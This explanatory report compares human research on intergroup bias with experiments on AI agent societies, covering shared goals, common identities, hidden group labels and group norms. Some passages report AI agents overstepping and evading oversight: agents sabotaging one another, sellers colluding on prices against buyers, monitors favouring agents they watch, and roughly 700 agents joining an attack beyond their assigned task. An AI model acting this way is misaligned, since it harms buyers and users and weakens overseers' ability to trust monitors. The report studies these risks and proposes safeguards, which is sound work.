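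A shared goal may still reduce bias without removing it, since bias might be even stronger in otherwise identical competitive games. Some bias could plausibly survive because an agent working for the whole team's success still has to decide whose information to trust. If it assumes that members of its own group are more reliable, it will favor them to help the team succeed.

The evidence in people is moderate. Several randomized experiments found that successful cooperation improves relations between groups, and the cricket league study found a change in behavior, but few studies isolate the effect of the shared goal or track it for long. For AI agents, the grade is "none" because neither the experiments by Abdurahman and colleagues nor those by Anthropic tested whether a shared goal reduces intergroup bias.

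### What a designer can change

The simplest precaution is to check that no two agents have incompatible assignments on the same system. A designer can also tell each agent who else is working there, what the others are trying to do and who settles disputes. Anthropic's agents had to discover all of this for themselves, and many did so only after they had started sabotaging one another.

Dividing the work so that each group needs the other is harder than it sounds. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 10 to 80 agents shared the goal of building a computer game. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided clashes mostly by having each agent work only on its own files, and assigning roles or a chief executive made little difference. A designer who wants cooperation therefore has to split the task so that neither group can finish with what it has, as Sherif's staff did with the tent parts.

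The first joint tasks should probably be easy, given how failure affected former rivals in Worchel's experiment. When joint work does fail, the log should record the cause. An entry that only links the failure to Gold agents could give Blue agents a reason to avoid them later, although no one has tested this.

Rewards are easiest to change during training, when a developer can score agents on the joint result instead of their own group's. After training, the nearest equivalent is a prompt that defines success for the whole team. Agents with a common interest can also harm outsiders. In Anthropic's pricing game, competing sellers with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round, at the buyers' expense.

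A shared budget can unite groups or make them rivals, depending on who decides how to spend it. When Anthropic had agents manage job queues on a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate, the agents flooded the system with requests. In one run, it accepted 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests. Separate budgets would prevent this competition, but the groups would have less reason to cooperate. A shared budget with fixed rules for dividing it gives them a reason to cooperate and less to fight over.

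## Does redrawing the group boundary reduce bias?

People who come to see two groups as one usually treat the former outsiders better, but those outside the larger group may not benefit. AI agents readily adopt a new group label and favor strangers who share it. However, a search found no experiment that gave rival groups of agents a common identity and measured whether their bias fell.

Recategorization is psychologists' term for a change in how people divide themselves and others into groups. Much of the research on it draws on Samuel Gaertner and John Dovidio's common in-group identity model. According to the model, much intergroup bias is extra goodwill toward "us" rather than hostility toward "them", so widening "us" should extend that goodwill to former outsiders. Lee's agents showed this kind of bias, as they were less kind to the out-group but no more hostile toward it.

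### Four ways to redraw a boundary

Take a society of four Blue and four Gold agents. A developer who wanted to change the boundary between them would have four main options:

| Form | What the agents would see | Why bias might fall |
|---|---|---|
| One common group | All eight are "Team Atlas", and the old labels are gone | Everyone is now in the in-group |
| Individuals only | A1 to A8, with no groups | There is no group to favor |
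| Dual identity | "Atlas, Blue unit" and "Atlas, Gold unit" | Everyone shares Atlas, and nobody gives up Blue or Gold |
| Crossed memberships | Half of each color are planners and half are reviewers | Most pairs of agents share at least one group |

With crossed memberships, each agent shares a group with five of the other seven agents instead of three, but that alone does not remove the bias. For example, if a Blue planner gives one extra point for each group it shares with a recipient, another Blue planner gets two extra points, a Gold planner or a Blue reviewer gets one, and a Gold reviewer gets none. Blue agents still get one more point than Gold agents in the same role. Crossing the groups reduces the bias only if the second membership makes the first one matter less.

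Redrawing the group boundary can reduce bias in people. Deschamps and Doise (1978), in *Crossed Category Memberships in Intergroup Relations*, found that children rated boys and girls more evenly when they were also divided into red and blue teams that each included both sexes.

### One group or six individuals

Gaertner, Mann and colleagues (1989), in *Reducing Intergroup Bias*, compared a common group with seeing only individuals. Students worked in two groups of three, and then all six met under one of three conditions:

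- **Two groups:** each group sat together and kept its own name.
- **One group:** members of the two groups sat in alternating seats and took a new name for all six.
- **Separate individuals:** the students sat apart and used individual names.

The students then rated one another. Bias was lower in the one-group and separate-individuals conditions than in the two-group condition. In the one-group condition, this was mainly because students liked the former out-group more, while in the separate-individuals condition it was mainly because they liked their former in-group less.

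A favoritism score can't show whether an agent has become more generous to the other group or less generous to its own. Suppose a Blue agent with ten points gives four to another Blue agent and two to a Gold agent, and keeps four. Its favoritism falls from two points to zero if a common identity raises Gold's share to four, or if seeing only individuals lowers Blue's share to two. The agent gives away eight points in the first case but only four in the second. A developer who wants agents to help one another should measure the total given as well as the gap between groups.

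The experiment changed seating and names together, so it cannot show which mattered more. It also measured liking, not behavior.

### Why a wider group can fail

*Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?* (Jeboda, Dovidio and Kunst, 2026) describes two ways people may resist a shared group identity. Members of a majority may treat their own traits as the standard for the shared group, so that "we are all Americans" becomes a reason to look down on Americans who differ from them. Members of a minority may be reluctant to give up an identity they value, so they tend to prefer a dual identity. Even when a common identity succeeds, people who feel that relations are harmonious may become less motivated to act against discrimination.

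The effect may also fade. Researchers can persuade six students for an hour that they are one group, but neighborhoods, schools and families keep reminding people of older divisions.

Widening the group boundary also creates new outsiders. In *Identity and Emergency Intervention*, Levine, Prosser and colleagues (2005) staged an accident in front of Manchester United supporters. Men who had first been reminded of their support for the club mostly helped a victim in a Manchester United shirt and seldom helped one in a Liverpool shirt. Men who had instead been reminded of a shared love of football helped supporters of either club but seldom helped a victim in a plain shirt. Each condition had only about ten men, but the study measured whether they actually helped.

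### A chatbot that argues for a wider "us"

Jeboda and colleagues tested recategorization on a larger scale. They had 658 white Americans with no Latin American ancestry discuss immigrants from Latin America with GPT-4o for five rounds. They randomly assigned participants to a chatbot that argued that everyone shares one American identity, that immigrants can be both American and Latin American, or that the two groups are separate. In a control group, the chatbot changed the subject to everyday technology.

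Participants then reported how they saw the immigrants and how willing they were to help them. To measure behavior, the researchers also offered participants email updates from three organizations that support immigrants.

| Average score | Control | Common identity | Dual identity | Separate identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees immigrants as a separate group | 3.40 | 2.90 | 2.94 | 3.34 |
| Sees immigrants as both American and Latin American | 4.66 | 4.76 | 5.23 | 4.81 |
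| Sees everyone as one group | 4.06 | 4.23 | 4.14 | 4.09 |
| Willingness to act, such as signing a petition (1–7) | 3.45 | 3.85 | 3.54 | 3.51 |
| Willingness to give, such as donating money (1–7) | 3.07 | 3.25 | 3.20 | 3.00 |
| Organizations signed up for (0–3) | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.17 |

Both shared-identity conversations made people less inclined to see immigrants as a separate group, by about 0.3 standard deviations. But the common-identity chatbot did not clearly achieve its main purpose of persuading people that everyone belonged to one group. The chatbot that argued for separation did not make people see the groups as more separate, either.

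The evidence that people became more helpful is weak. Willingness to act was significantly higher after the common-identity conversation (d = 0.24), but email sign-ups barely changed. The difference in willingness was the only significant result among nine comparisons of helping. If the chatbot had no effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one of the nine would still reach significance 37% of the time.

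Exclusions make the positive results less certain. The researchers had planned to drop anyone who could not identify the chatbot's main topic, but 65% of people in the common-identity condition failed this check. Many of them thought the topic was dual identity, so the researchers accepted that answer too. They still dropped 35% of people in this condition and 25% in the dual-identity condition, compared with 2% in the control group. People who failed the check may also have been the hardest to persuade, so removing them could make the conversations look more effective than they were.

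### What agents do when their group changes

Chen tested whether agents would change groups and whom they favored afterward. Each society had a rich group, a middle group and a poor group, with four agents in each, and every agent could see everyone's wealth. After ten rounds, each agent received an offer to join another group for free and keep its wealth.

Almost no agents accepted an offer to move to another group. Across 2,304 offers, agents on eight of the fifteen OpenAI models never moved, and on six others they accepted at most 10% of the time. Poor agents rarely moved to richer groups, usually saying that members of their own group had supported them. An invitation from a richer group persuaded all the agents on GPT-4o mini and 93% on GPT-4o, but at most 3% on six of the stronger models.

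Chen then gave every agent scripted futures in which it had either stayed in its group or joined another. When it had moved, the agent divided points between two strangers, one with its old label and one with its new one. On 14 of the 15 models, the agent favored the stranger with the new label. GPT-5.6 Terra gave that stranger nearly all ten points.

This is good evidence that an agent favors whichever group it currently belongs to, at least when it deals with strangers. It suggests that giving everyone the same new label could extend that favoritism to former outsiders. But these agents became no fairer, because they favored their new group and now gave less to strangers from the old one.

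The results were different for individuals the models already knew. Luna, Astra and three other models kept giving more to old group members who had treated them well, while Terra and several others switched entirely to their new group. In most models, established members were also slow to accept a newcomer, giving about nine points to a longtime member and one to the newcomer. If a developer moves a single agent from Gold to Blue, the Blue agents therefore probably won't treat it like a longtime member.

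A merger would avoid part of this problem because every agent would receive the new label at once. But the agents' logs would still show who had favored whom under the old labels. Merging the groups before they build up a history would probably work better than merging them afterward, and updating the tags in old log entries might also help, but nobody has tested either.

Earlier work on single models showed that changing a model's identity can reverse its bias instead of removing it. In *Persona Setting Pitfall*, Dong, Chin and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o to rate political statements from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree). Without an assigned identity, it preferred Democratic positions. They then told it that it was a Democrat or a Republican.

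| Identity in the prompt | Republican statements | Democratic statements | Democratic lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.53 | 2.43 | 3.96 |
| Democrat | −2.54 | 2.84 | 5.38 |
| Republican | 0.90 | −0.54 | −1.44 |

Adopting the disfavored group's identity reduced the size of the gap from 3.96 to 1.44, while an instruction not to discriminate reduced it only to 3.00. Dong and colleagues count this as successful mitigation, but the model now preferred the Republican statements, as one would expect of a model playing a Republican. In a similar test on gender, GPT-4o initially rejected hostile statements about women more strongly than hostile statements about men. Telling it to suppose it was a man nearly closed the gap, but partly by making it reject the statements about women less strongly.

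The model answered survey questions with no other agents present, so its answers provide little evidence about how agents treat one another. They do show why an audit should report the direction of a bias as well as its size.

### Indirect evidence on a common identity

The agent experiments closest to redrawing the group boundary vary how much agents have in common, or give them a common task. *Truth or Tribe* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) varied how similar the agents' assigned personas were. After an agent answered a question correctly, it saw two wrong answers, one from a peer with a similar persona and one from a peer with a dissimilar one. Agents adopted the similar peer's error more often, and this preference grew steadily with the difference in similarity between the two peers. The paper also tested three changes to agents' prompts, but none told the agents that they belonged to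 one group.

If bias depends on how similar agents seem, emphasizing what they share might reduce it. But Lei and colleagues changed the personas themselves, and just stating that two very different agents are both on Team Atlas may have a much smaller effect.

Del Giudice and colleagues' cooperative games are a partial test of dual identity, because the agents shared one objective while their model families remained visible. Being on the same team did not stop factions from forming, but a stronger common identity might have worked better, since no prompt gave the agents a shared name.

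Dual identity is also less useful for agents than for people. Its main advantage is that people can keep an identity they value, but an agent just assigned to Blue has little reason to value being Blue. Chen's agents were reluctant to leave their group because they had a history of good treatment, and they followed the new label once a script had moved them. If the old label carries no useful information, a developer can replace it instead of keeping both.

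There is some indirect evidence that crossed memberships reduce bias. When Chen printed each agent's wealth beside its name, favoritism fell, from 6.7 points to 4.0 in GPT-4.1 mini. This happened even when all the groups were equally rich. Wealth is not a group membership, but the result suggests that a second visible attribute can make agents rely less on the group label.

### When the shared identity is "AI"

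The most obvious identity that Blue and Gold agents share is being AI. That identity would include agents from every developer but exclude people.

Wang and colleagues tested whether agents already treat people as an out-group. Their agents, all running on GPT-4o mini, did Tajfel's matrix task. When both groups consisted of agents, they gave an average of about 15 points to the in-group and 9 to the out-group in one matrix. When the prompt described the other group as human, they gave each group close to 12 points on average. The bias also disappeared in the other two matrices, including the one where it had been largest.

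These agents did not favor AI over people by default, even though the group boundary was now meaningful. Wang and colleagues think the models have learned a norm of treating people fairly, which applies only when an agent believes it is dealing with a person. When the researchers tampered with the agents' beliefs about who was human, the bias against the supposedly human group returned, so anyone who can alter an agent's stored beliefs might be able to turn it against people.

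The experiment has several weaknesses. It used only one older model, and the agents could not keep any points, a condition that raised the same model's label effect from 1.5 points to 2.7 in Chen's tests. Each agent was playing a middle-school student, which makes "human" an odd description of the other group. The researchers created doubt only by tampering, so they did not test agents that were simply unsure, as many agents that receive anonymous messages must be.

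Agents can also favor other AI systems selectively. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) tested five models in seven work settings for welfare regard, meaning consideration, for its own sake, of how one's actions benefit or harm another. For example, an agent could comfort a subordinate agent after an abusive code review, or give up its place in a computing queue so that a coworker could finish. Claude Opus 4.8 acted in ways consistent with welfare regard 38% of the time on average, and the other four models did so 27% to 32% of the time. Two of the researchers were in Anthropic's Fellows program.

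Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more regard for their own model families than for others, while Grok 4.3 showed less regard for other Grok models. Averaged across settings, the difference was at most 13 percentage points, but it could be much larger in a single setting. In a procurement task, Cassel and colleagues changed the name that Opus 4.8 saw without changing the model behind it. The name clearly affected Opus's choices, but the actual model had no clear effect. Opus gave resources to GPT-5.5 labeled as Opus 4.8 in 51% of trials, but to another Opus 4.8 labeled as GPT-5.5 in only 15%.

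Opus seldom mentioned the name in its justifications. It usually defended sharing with a model presented as Claude as efficient, and refusing another model as necessary for its own task. Opus rated the two models about equally capable, so a difference in expected ability does not explain the unequal treatment. Chen found almost no label effect in the newer Opus 5.5, but used arbitrary labels such as colors, so it is unclear whether that model would favor the name "Claude".

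Cassel and colleagues measured behavior that looks like regard between models, but they note that a habit of being helpful or an assumption of shared goals could also produce it, so the results don't prove that the models care about one another. For safety, the behavior may matter more than the motive. Developers often use one AI model to monitor another, and a monitor that sides with the agent it is watching defeats the purpose. Cassel and colleagues also worry that regard between agents could make misaligned ones (agents pursuing aims their developers did not intend) more likely to cooperate, though they say nobody has established such a link in current models.

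In 2026, roughly 700 agents joined an attack involving the AI company Hugging Face that was outside their assigned task. Cassel and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, which found that agents joined from "a general inclination to help their peers". Some risked their own task scores to test techniques for the others. Cassel and colleagues suggest that these agents may have regarded the whole swarm as a larger self, in which case they were not helping others at all. If so, a common identity could have contributed to the harm.

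Other evidence suggests that AI agents do not always side with one another. In a 2024 study of trust games, *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, most language models sent less money to AI partners than to people. In Anthropic's turf wars, copies of the same model sabotaged one another. Still, a common AI identity could do much more serious harm than unequal treatment of Blue and Gold, and no experiment has shown that it would reduce that inequality. A prompt should therefore not use "we are all AI agents" to reduce bias.

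### Evidence grades and a safer shared identity

The evidence in people is moderate. There are dozens of randomized studies, and the football experiment found a change in behavior. But few of the studies were large, and the chatbot trial did not detect one. The evidence for AI agents is graded "none". Chen showed that a new label redirects favoritism, which is a reason to try giving agents a common identity, but no study has shown that doing so reduces bias between groups.

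A developer who wants to redraw the group boundary could name the group after its task and include people in it. For an insurance claim, the prompt might list three agents, the claims officer, and the customer as one team responsible for settling the claim fairly. However, agents could still mistreat customers whose claims belong to other teams.

Any agent that monitors the others should stay out of the shared group, and its prompt should not name the model family of the agents it checks. The software should also use a trusted channel to identify which participants are human, so that fair treatment of people does not depend on an agent's guess.

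## Does hiding group labels reduce bias?

Hiding group labels works well on AI agents, because an agent can't favor a group it can't identify. The labels have to be hidden from the start, since agents that have already learned who belongs to which group can use names instead. The same method has had mixed results in people, and in one large trial it hurt the applicants it was supposed to help.

### Blind auditions and anonymous résumés

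The best-known example comes from American orchestras, many of which began to put a screen between the musician and the jury in the 1970s and 1980s. In 2000, the economists Claudia Goldin and Cecilia Rouse reported that a screen raised a woman's chance of advancing from certain preliminary rounds by 50%. Critics, including the statistician Andrew Gelman, have replied that the estimates are very imprecise. In the raw figures, women also seemed to do worse behind a screen, relative to men. Goldin and Rouse had acknowledged both problems. They thought that screens had attracted weaker female candidates, so they compared the same musicians with and without a screen. That approach is reasonable, but the sample is small and the orchestras chose when to adopt screens, so the study is suggestive at best.

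A French trial provides better evidence. Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon (2015), in *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés*, worked with the public employment service, which was already selecting qualified candidates for employers. They randomly assigned participating firms to receive either ordinary résumés or anonymous ones without the candidate's name, address, sex, nationality, photograph, age and family details. In total, 1,005 firms took part, 62% of those invited.

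Anonymous résumés put minority candidates in France at a greater disadvantage, according to *Discrimination à l'embauche et CV Anomymes, en France*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs policy trials. With ordinary résumés, minority candidates were 2.4 percentage points less likely than others to get an interview. With anonymous ones, they were 13 points less likely. The gap in hiring also widened by 3.7 points.

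The likely explanation is that the volunteering firms were unusually friendly to minority candidates. With ordinary résumés, they interviewed and hired more minority candidates than the firms that declined. They also seemed to make allowances for candidates from disadvantaged groups, such as giving less weight to employment gaps, which they could no longer do without names and addresses. The French government abandoned the policy in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Discrimination in Hiring and Anonymous CVs in France (CV Anonymes)*.

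The trial does not show what would happen if anonymity were compulsory, since the firms most likely to discriminate may not have taken part. In the American and Canadian studies that J-PAL cites, researchers sent employers résumés that differed in the applicant's apparent ethnic origin, and minority applicants consistently received fewer interview offers. Hiding the name should help with employers like those. It is therefore worth checking which way a label shifts decisions before hiding it.

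### Model families with true, false and missing names

Among AI agents, the most thorough test is the one by Del Giudice and colleagues. They formed groups of 9, 12 or 25 agents from three, four or five model families: Gemma, GPT-OSS, Nemotron, Qwen and GLM. The groups played two cooperative games:

- **Leader Election:** every agent votes each round, and the group succeeds if one candidate gets at least 75% of the votes within 20 rounds.
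- **Exclusion:** the agents vote each round to remove one of their number, which takes about two-thirds of the votes. The group succeeds if it shrinks to a set size in time.

Agents gained nothing from being elected and lost nothing from being removed, so they had no incentive to favor any model family. The researchers ran each setup 50 times and varied only what the agents saw. An agent might see a peer listed as "agent_0", as "agent_0 (Qwen)", with another family's name, or with a color such as teal.

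The table shows how closely the communities agents formed matched their labels, measured by adjusted mutual information (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match). Each range covers three group sizes, with families of equal and unequal size. For groups without labels, communities are compared with the agents' real families instead.

| What agents saw | Leader Election | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|
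| No labels | 0.02–0.08 | 0.02–0.08 |
| True family names | 0.24–0.53 | 0.55–0.76 |
| Shuffled family names | 0.18–0.35 | 0.55–0.69 |
| Shuffled colors | 0.18–0.31 | 0.72–0.95 |

Factions appeared in all 24 experiments with true or shuffled family names and in none of the 12 without labels. They may have been stronger in Exclusion because the target size equaled that of the smallest family, which let one family win by voting everyone else out.

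Shuffling the names tests whether the label or the underlying model causes the split. A Qwen model presented as Gemma will end up with the other Qwen models if agents side with those who reason or write as they do, and with the models called Gemma if they go by the label. In Leader Election with 12 agents and equal families, the split's match with the announced families was 0.23, compared with 0.04 for the real families. In Exclusion, the figures were 0.58 and 0.03.

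Only two experiments also showed factions along real family lines, and both had groups of four, three and two agents. With those group sizes, if every agent gets a false name, all members of one family must share the same one, so grouping by false name overlaps with grouping by real family.

The agents also could not reliably detect a false label. When asked which family they belonged to, unlabeled models answered correctly 35% of the time. Models given a false label repeated it 78% of the time and named their real family 11% of the time.

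The color results matter most for designers because they show that any tag shared by several agents can act as a group label. Replacing "Qwen" with "teal" removes the name's reputation but still marks the agents as a group. In Exclusion, agents split even more cleanly along shuffled colors than along shuffled family names.

### What the labels cost

The absence of factions in unlabeled groups is limited evidence that hiding labels reduces bias. Those agents could hardly sort themselves by families they couldn't see, unless they recognized one another's style. The researchers also looked only for splits along family lines, so unlabeled groups may have split in other ways. Whether the groups completed their work is better evidence.

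Del Giudice and colleagues added a third task with correct answers. The agents elected a representative, whose answer to a graduate-level science question from the GPQA-Diamond benchmark counted as the group's. Each cell in the table gives the result without labels, then the result with true family names.

| Task | Agents | Success | Rounds | Tokens (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader Election | 9 | 100% → 96% | 6.9 → 9.8 | 91 → 161 |
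| Leader Election | 12 | 99% → 86% | 7.2 → 10.5 | 114 → 208 |
| Leader Election | 25 | 99% → 84% | 7.9 → 10.9 | 216 → 403 |
| Exclusion | 9 | 100% → 89% | 12.0 → 13.9 | 166 → 227 |
| Exclusion | 12 | 83% → 50% | 17.3 → 18.8 | 219 → 295 |
| Exclusion | 25 | 8% → 0% | 29.9 → 30.0 | 623 → 711 |
| Science questions | 9 | 82% → 75% | 8.4 → 11.0 | 316 → 346 |
| Science questions | 12 | 72% → 64% | 12.6 → 14.5 | 395 → 430 |

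Across the two games, labels increased the number of rounds by an average of 30% and the number of tokens (the units of text a model writes) by 55%. The average success rate fell from 96% to 81%, leaving out Exclusion with 25 agents, which almost no group won. Labeled groups used 1.5 to 2.2 times as many tokens per success as unlabeled groups.

On the science questions, a group failed if it answered incorrectly or could not agree on a representative in time. The success rate combines both kinds of failure, so the lower scores do not show that labels made the agents worse at science.

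This study used only open models of moderate size, and the agents did little except vote and send short messages. Hiding labels could help less in work where agents rarely need to agree.

### Debates without "self" and "peer"

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, ran a related experiment on multi-agent debate, in which several agents answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. The prompt normally marks which answer is the agent's own and which comes from a peer. They removed those marks to hide who had written each answer.

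They looked at cases in which an agent and its peer disagreed, and calculated:

Δ = share of cases in which the agent adopts the peer's answer − share in which it keeps its own

In their mathematical model, an agent treats each answer as evidence, and who gave the answer affects how much it counts:

Δ = [(b_peer − b_self) + (w_peer − w_self)] ÷ B

In this equation, b is how strongly the agent already believed each answer, w is the weight it gives to the source, and B is the total of its updated beliefs. Without the marks, the agent has no basis for weighting the sources differently, so the second difference disappears. If both agents run on the same model, the first difference also averages to zero.

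The largest change was in Qwen 32B on medical questions. With the marks, it switched to its peer's answer in 80% of disagreements and kept its own in 19%, so Δ was 0.61. Without them, it switched in 51% and kept its own in 49%. In 18 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark, the marks pushed agents toward the peer's answer.

Some of this improvement was guaranteed, because an agent that can't tell which answer was its own should choose each about equally often. But Δ did not always end up closer to zero. For Llama 8B on the medical questions, it went from 0.15 to −0.16.

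Whether agents gave up right or wrong answers matters more. On the medical questions, hiding the marks reduced the rate at which Qwen 32B abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one by 64%, but reduced its rate of useful corrections by only 15%. Suppose that with the marks visible, an agent abandoned 50 of 100 correct answers and fixed 80 of 100 wrong ones, for a net gain of 30. With them hidden, it would abandon 18 and fix 68, for a net gain of 50.

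Choi and colleagues studied the distinction between self and others, not between groups, so their results are only indirect evidence about intergroup bias. The results do show that hiding a source's identity can improve decisions even when agents trust others too much rather than too little.

### Names that replace labels

Lee's agents never saw a label in the hidden condition, and they treated both groups alike for 500 turns. The agents in Chen's main experiment, however, had ten rounds of logs that listed who belonged to which group. When the software then hid the labels for a test decision, most models still favored their own group.

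Earlier researchers had interpreted this kind of leftover favoritism as a lasting group bias. Chen tested a simpler explanation, that the agents remembered which group each name belonged to. An agent that has read "A7 (Blue team)" thirty times can identify A7 as Blue without a label. So Chen gave the two candidates new random names and left the agent's log unchanged.

| | Familiar names | New names |
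|---|---|---|
| **Labels visible** | Favors its own group | Favors its own group about as much |
| **Labels hidden** | Still favors its own group | Shows almost no favoritism |

Removing both the group labels and the familiar names cut favoritism to about zero on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models. GPT-5.6 Luna's score dropped by the full ten points, and Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 6.58 to 0.11. Changing the names but leaving the labels visible made almost no difference on 11 of the 15 models and changed the score by at most 1.4 points on the other four.

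Either a label or a familiar name is therefore enough to sustain the bias. Hiding labels in a system that has been running for weeks is likely to help little unless the developer also changes the agents' names or removes the group tags from their memories. Chen's results do not show how well removing the tags would work.

Renaming agents also erases what they have learned about which individuals are reliable. One compromise would be to rename everyone once, when the labels disappear, and then keep the new names fixed. Agents could then build records of one another that contain no group labels. Chen tested only single decisions under new names, so it is unclear whether bias would stay low as those records grew.

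### Recognition by writing style

Text can reveal a group even without a label or a name. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, had language models choose between two descriptions of the same product, scientific paper or film, one written by a person and the other by a model. Nothing indicated which was which. To check whether the models' versions were simply better, the researchers also asked people to choose. These are the results for descriptions by GPT-4:

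| Item | Models preferred GPT-4's text | People preferred GPT-4's text |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

The gap for products is too large to dismiss, but only 13 people took part and the models are now old. For films described by GPT-3.5, models and people made almost the same choices. Models may also apply different criteria than people for what makes a description useful, which isn't the same as favoring other AIs.

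Models show a similar pattern in hiring. The original abstract of Xu, Li and Jiang's *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025), reports that models screening résumés preferred those they had written themselves, even when the content was equally good. The preference over human-written résumés ranged from 68% to 88%. Removing the applicant's name would not correct this preference.

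Style mattered much less in cooperative games. Del Giudice and colleagues found that models could predict messages from their own family slightly better than those from other families, regardless of the labels. But without labels, the agents did not form factions based on this similarity. The agents in that study exchanged messages to coordinate votes, whereas the other two studies asked models to choose between pieces of writing. Style is therefore a greater concern when agents judge essays, proposals or applications, especially if people wrote some of them.

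A developer could reduce the problem by letting agents exchange only fixed fields, such as a price or a test result. The developer could also have one model rewrite every text in the same style, but that model could change the meaning or favor some authors itself.

### Information that agents lose

The French employers used names to make allowances, and agents might use a model family's name to find the best peer for a task. Accurate names may have helped a little on the science questions, where groups of nine succeeded 75% of the time with true names and 72% with false ones. But groups without names succeeded 82% of the time, so names did more harm than good overall.

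The capability descriptions that Del Giudice and colleagues suggest using instead of group labels could themselves act as group labels. If every Qwen agent is described as "strong at mathematics" and every Gemma agent as "strong at writing", the descriptions divide the agents exactly as the family names did, and the color experiments suggest that this division alone could be enough to cause bias. Individual test scores would be safer than categories, because few agents would share the same score.

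Some labels protect the group they identify. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, agents treated humans evenly only while they believed they were dealing with humans. Hiding who is human could therefore expose humans to the bias that agents show one another.

### Evidence grades

The evidence that hiding group labels reduces bias in people is weak. Experiments with altered résumés show that group membership affects decisions, but a large trial that hid this information found more discrimination, and the study of blind orchestra auditions was not randomized.

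There is strong evidence that AI agents show less intergroup bias when group labels are absent from the start. Lee's simulations and those by Del Giudice and colleagues agree on this across many model families. Both measure behavior, and in Lee's the effect held for 500 turns. This evidence applies to labels that carry no useful information. It does not apply to agents that already know who belongs to which group, since Chen found that hiding labels from them was not enough.

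### Hiding labels while keeping records

Someone still has to know which agent did what. If an agent leaks a customer's data, its operator needs to find the model, the version and the company responsible. Del Giudice and colleagues therefore propose leaving this information with the orchestrator, the program that assigns work and passes messages between agents. For an invented billing agent, the division could look like this:

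| Item | What other agents see | What the orchestrator logs |
|---|---|---|
| Name | K4 | K4 is billing-agent-3 |
| Model | Nothing | Qwen, with its version number |
| Team | Nothing | Billing |
| Skill | Its own score on a relevant test | The full test results |
| Message | The text without group names | The original text |

The orchestrator has to remove labels everywhere they appear, including email addresses, file names and the output of software tools. Partial removal works poorly. In Lee's societies, 34% to 80% of the trust gap remained when labels appeared only twice per turn. An agent's own instructions should not name its group either, because the agent may tell others. Agents in the unlabeled games did not have this information, and none of their messages mentioned a model family.

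Agents must not be able to read the log, but auditors should use it to match each decision to the real groups and check whether agents still favor one group. If they do, even though the groups do equally good work, then a name, a stylistic habit or an overlooked message header is probably revealing which group each agent belongs to.

An agent that monitors other agents can likewise judge K4's actions without knowing which company built it, and the person who reads the report can look up the company afterward.

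## Do group norms and individual track records reduce bias?

AI agents that have seen everyone treat both groups equally show almost no bias. Most of the stronger models also favor a generous outsider over a stingy member of their own group. But both findings come from one study with scripted histories, and nobody has shown how to establish an even-handed norm among agents that act freely. In people, attempts to change norms have sometimes improved behavior, but in one large trial they increased discrimination.

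A group norm is what people see members of a group do or approve of, and it can affect how they treat a whole category of others. An individual track record is what one person or agent has done, regardless of group, and it mainly affects how others treat that individual.

### A radio drama in Rwanda

The best-known field experiment on norms took place in Rwanda ten years after the 1994 genocide. In *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media*, Paluck (2009) tested a radio soap opera about two fictional communities whose conflict resembled the one between Hutus and Tutsis. Some characters made friends across the divide, and a young couple from opposite sides started a youth coalition for peace. Paluck matched 12 real communities in pairs and randomly assigned one in each pair to hear this program and the other to hear a soap opera about health. Forty adults in each community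 gathered monthly for a year to listen.

The program did little to convince listeners of the beliefs it tried to teach, such as the idea that bystanders to violence share responsibility for it. It had more effect on what listeners thought people should do. For someone with a 50% chance of advising their children to marry within their own group, a year of the program would have lowered that chance to about 40%. Listeners also agreed more that people should speak up when they disagree with something.

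To measure behavior, Paluck gave each community a stereo to share and had researchers discreetly record the discussion about who would look after it. Across the six communities that had heard the health program, people raised one objection to the first proposal and made one comment about their ability to cooperate. Across the other six, people raised seven objections and made seven comments about cooperating.

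These results support changing norms as a way to change behavior, but they provide less evidence about intergroup bias. The stereo discussion measured openness and cooperation within a community, and the pattern was the same in communities with only one ethnic group. Beliefs and norms are also hard to tell apart. Paluck counted "It is naive to trust" as a norm, although it reads like a belief.

### Messages that worked and messages that backfired

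Later experiments measured hostile or discriminatory behavior directly. In *Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted*, Munger (2016) identified white men on Twitter who had used a racist slur against other users, and sent some of them a reprimand from an account he controlled. He varied whether the account appeared to belong to a white or a black man and whether it had many or few followers. Only reprimands from apparently white men with many followers significantly reduced use of the slur. The 50 men who received this type of reprimand used the slur an estimated 186 fewer times in total over the next month, or about four fewer uses each.

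The same reprimand worked only when it came from a prominent member of the man's own group. Among men who gave their name or photograph, that effect disappeared, and a reprimand from a black man with few followers increased their use of the slur.

In Dur, Gomez-Gonzalez and Nesseler (2022), *How to Reduce Discrimination?*, an official message meant to reduce discrimination increased it. The Norwegian Football Federation emailed 466 randomly chosen amateur clubs, asking coaches to keep soccer open to everyone and mentioning that players with foreign names were less likely to get a reply. About two weeks later, the researchers sent those clubs and 501 others a request to join a training session, signed with either a Norwegian or a foreign name. Compared with coaches who had not received the email, those who had gave many more positive replies to Norwegian names but only slightly more to foreign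 ones, which widened the gap.

The email may have made discrimination seem normal by reporting how common it was, but as Dur and colleagues point out, that doesn't explain why replies to Norwegian names rose. Perhaps coaches wanted to expose more Norwegians to a diverse sport. Whatever the reason, developers should be careful about telling agents that others in the system favor their own team, because the agents might conclude that they should do the same.

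Norms may also spread less easily than their supporters hope. *Changing climates of conflict* (2016) describes an experiment in 56 American schools, in which small groups of students took a public stand against conflict. It reported a 30% drop in disciplinary reports of student conflict, but *Correction* (Paluck, Shepherd and Aronow, 2018) lowered the figure to 25% and noted that the overall effect was not statistically significant. In *The network dynamics of antiprejudice norms* (2025), videos and workshops improved attitudes toward other groups, but friends' attitudes had limited influence.

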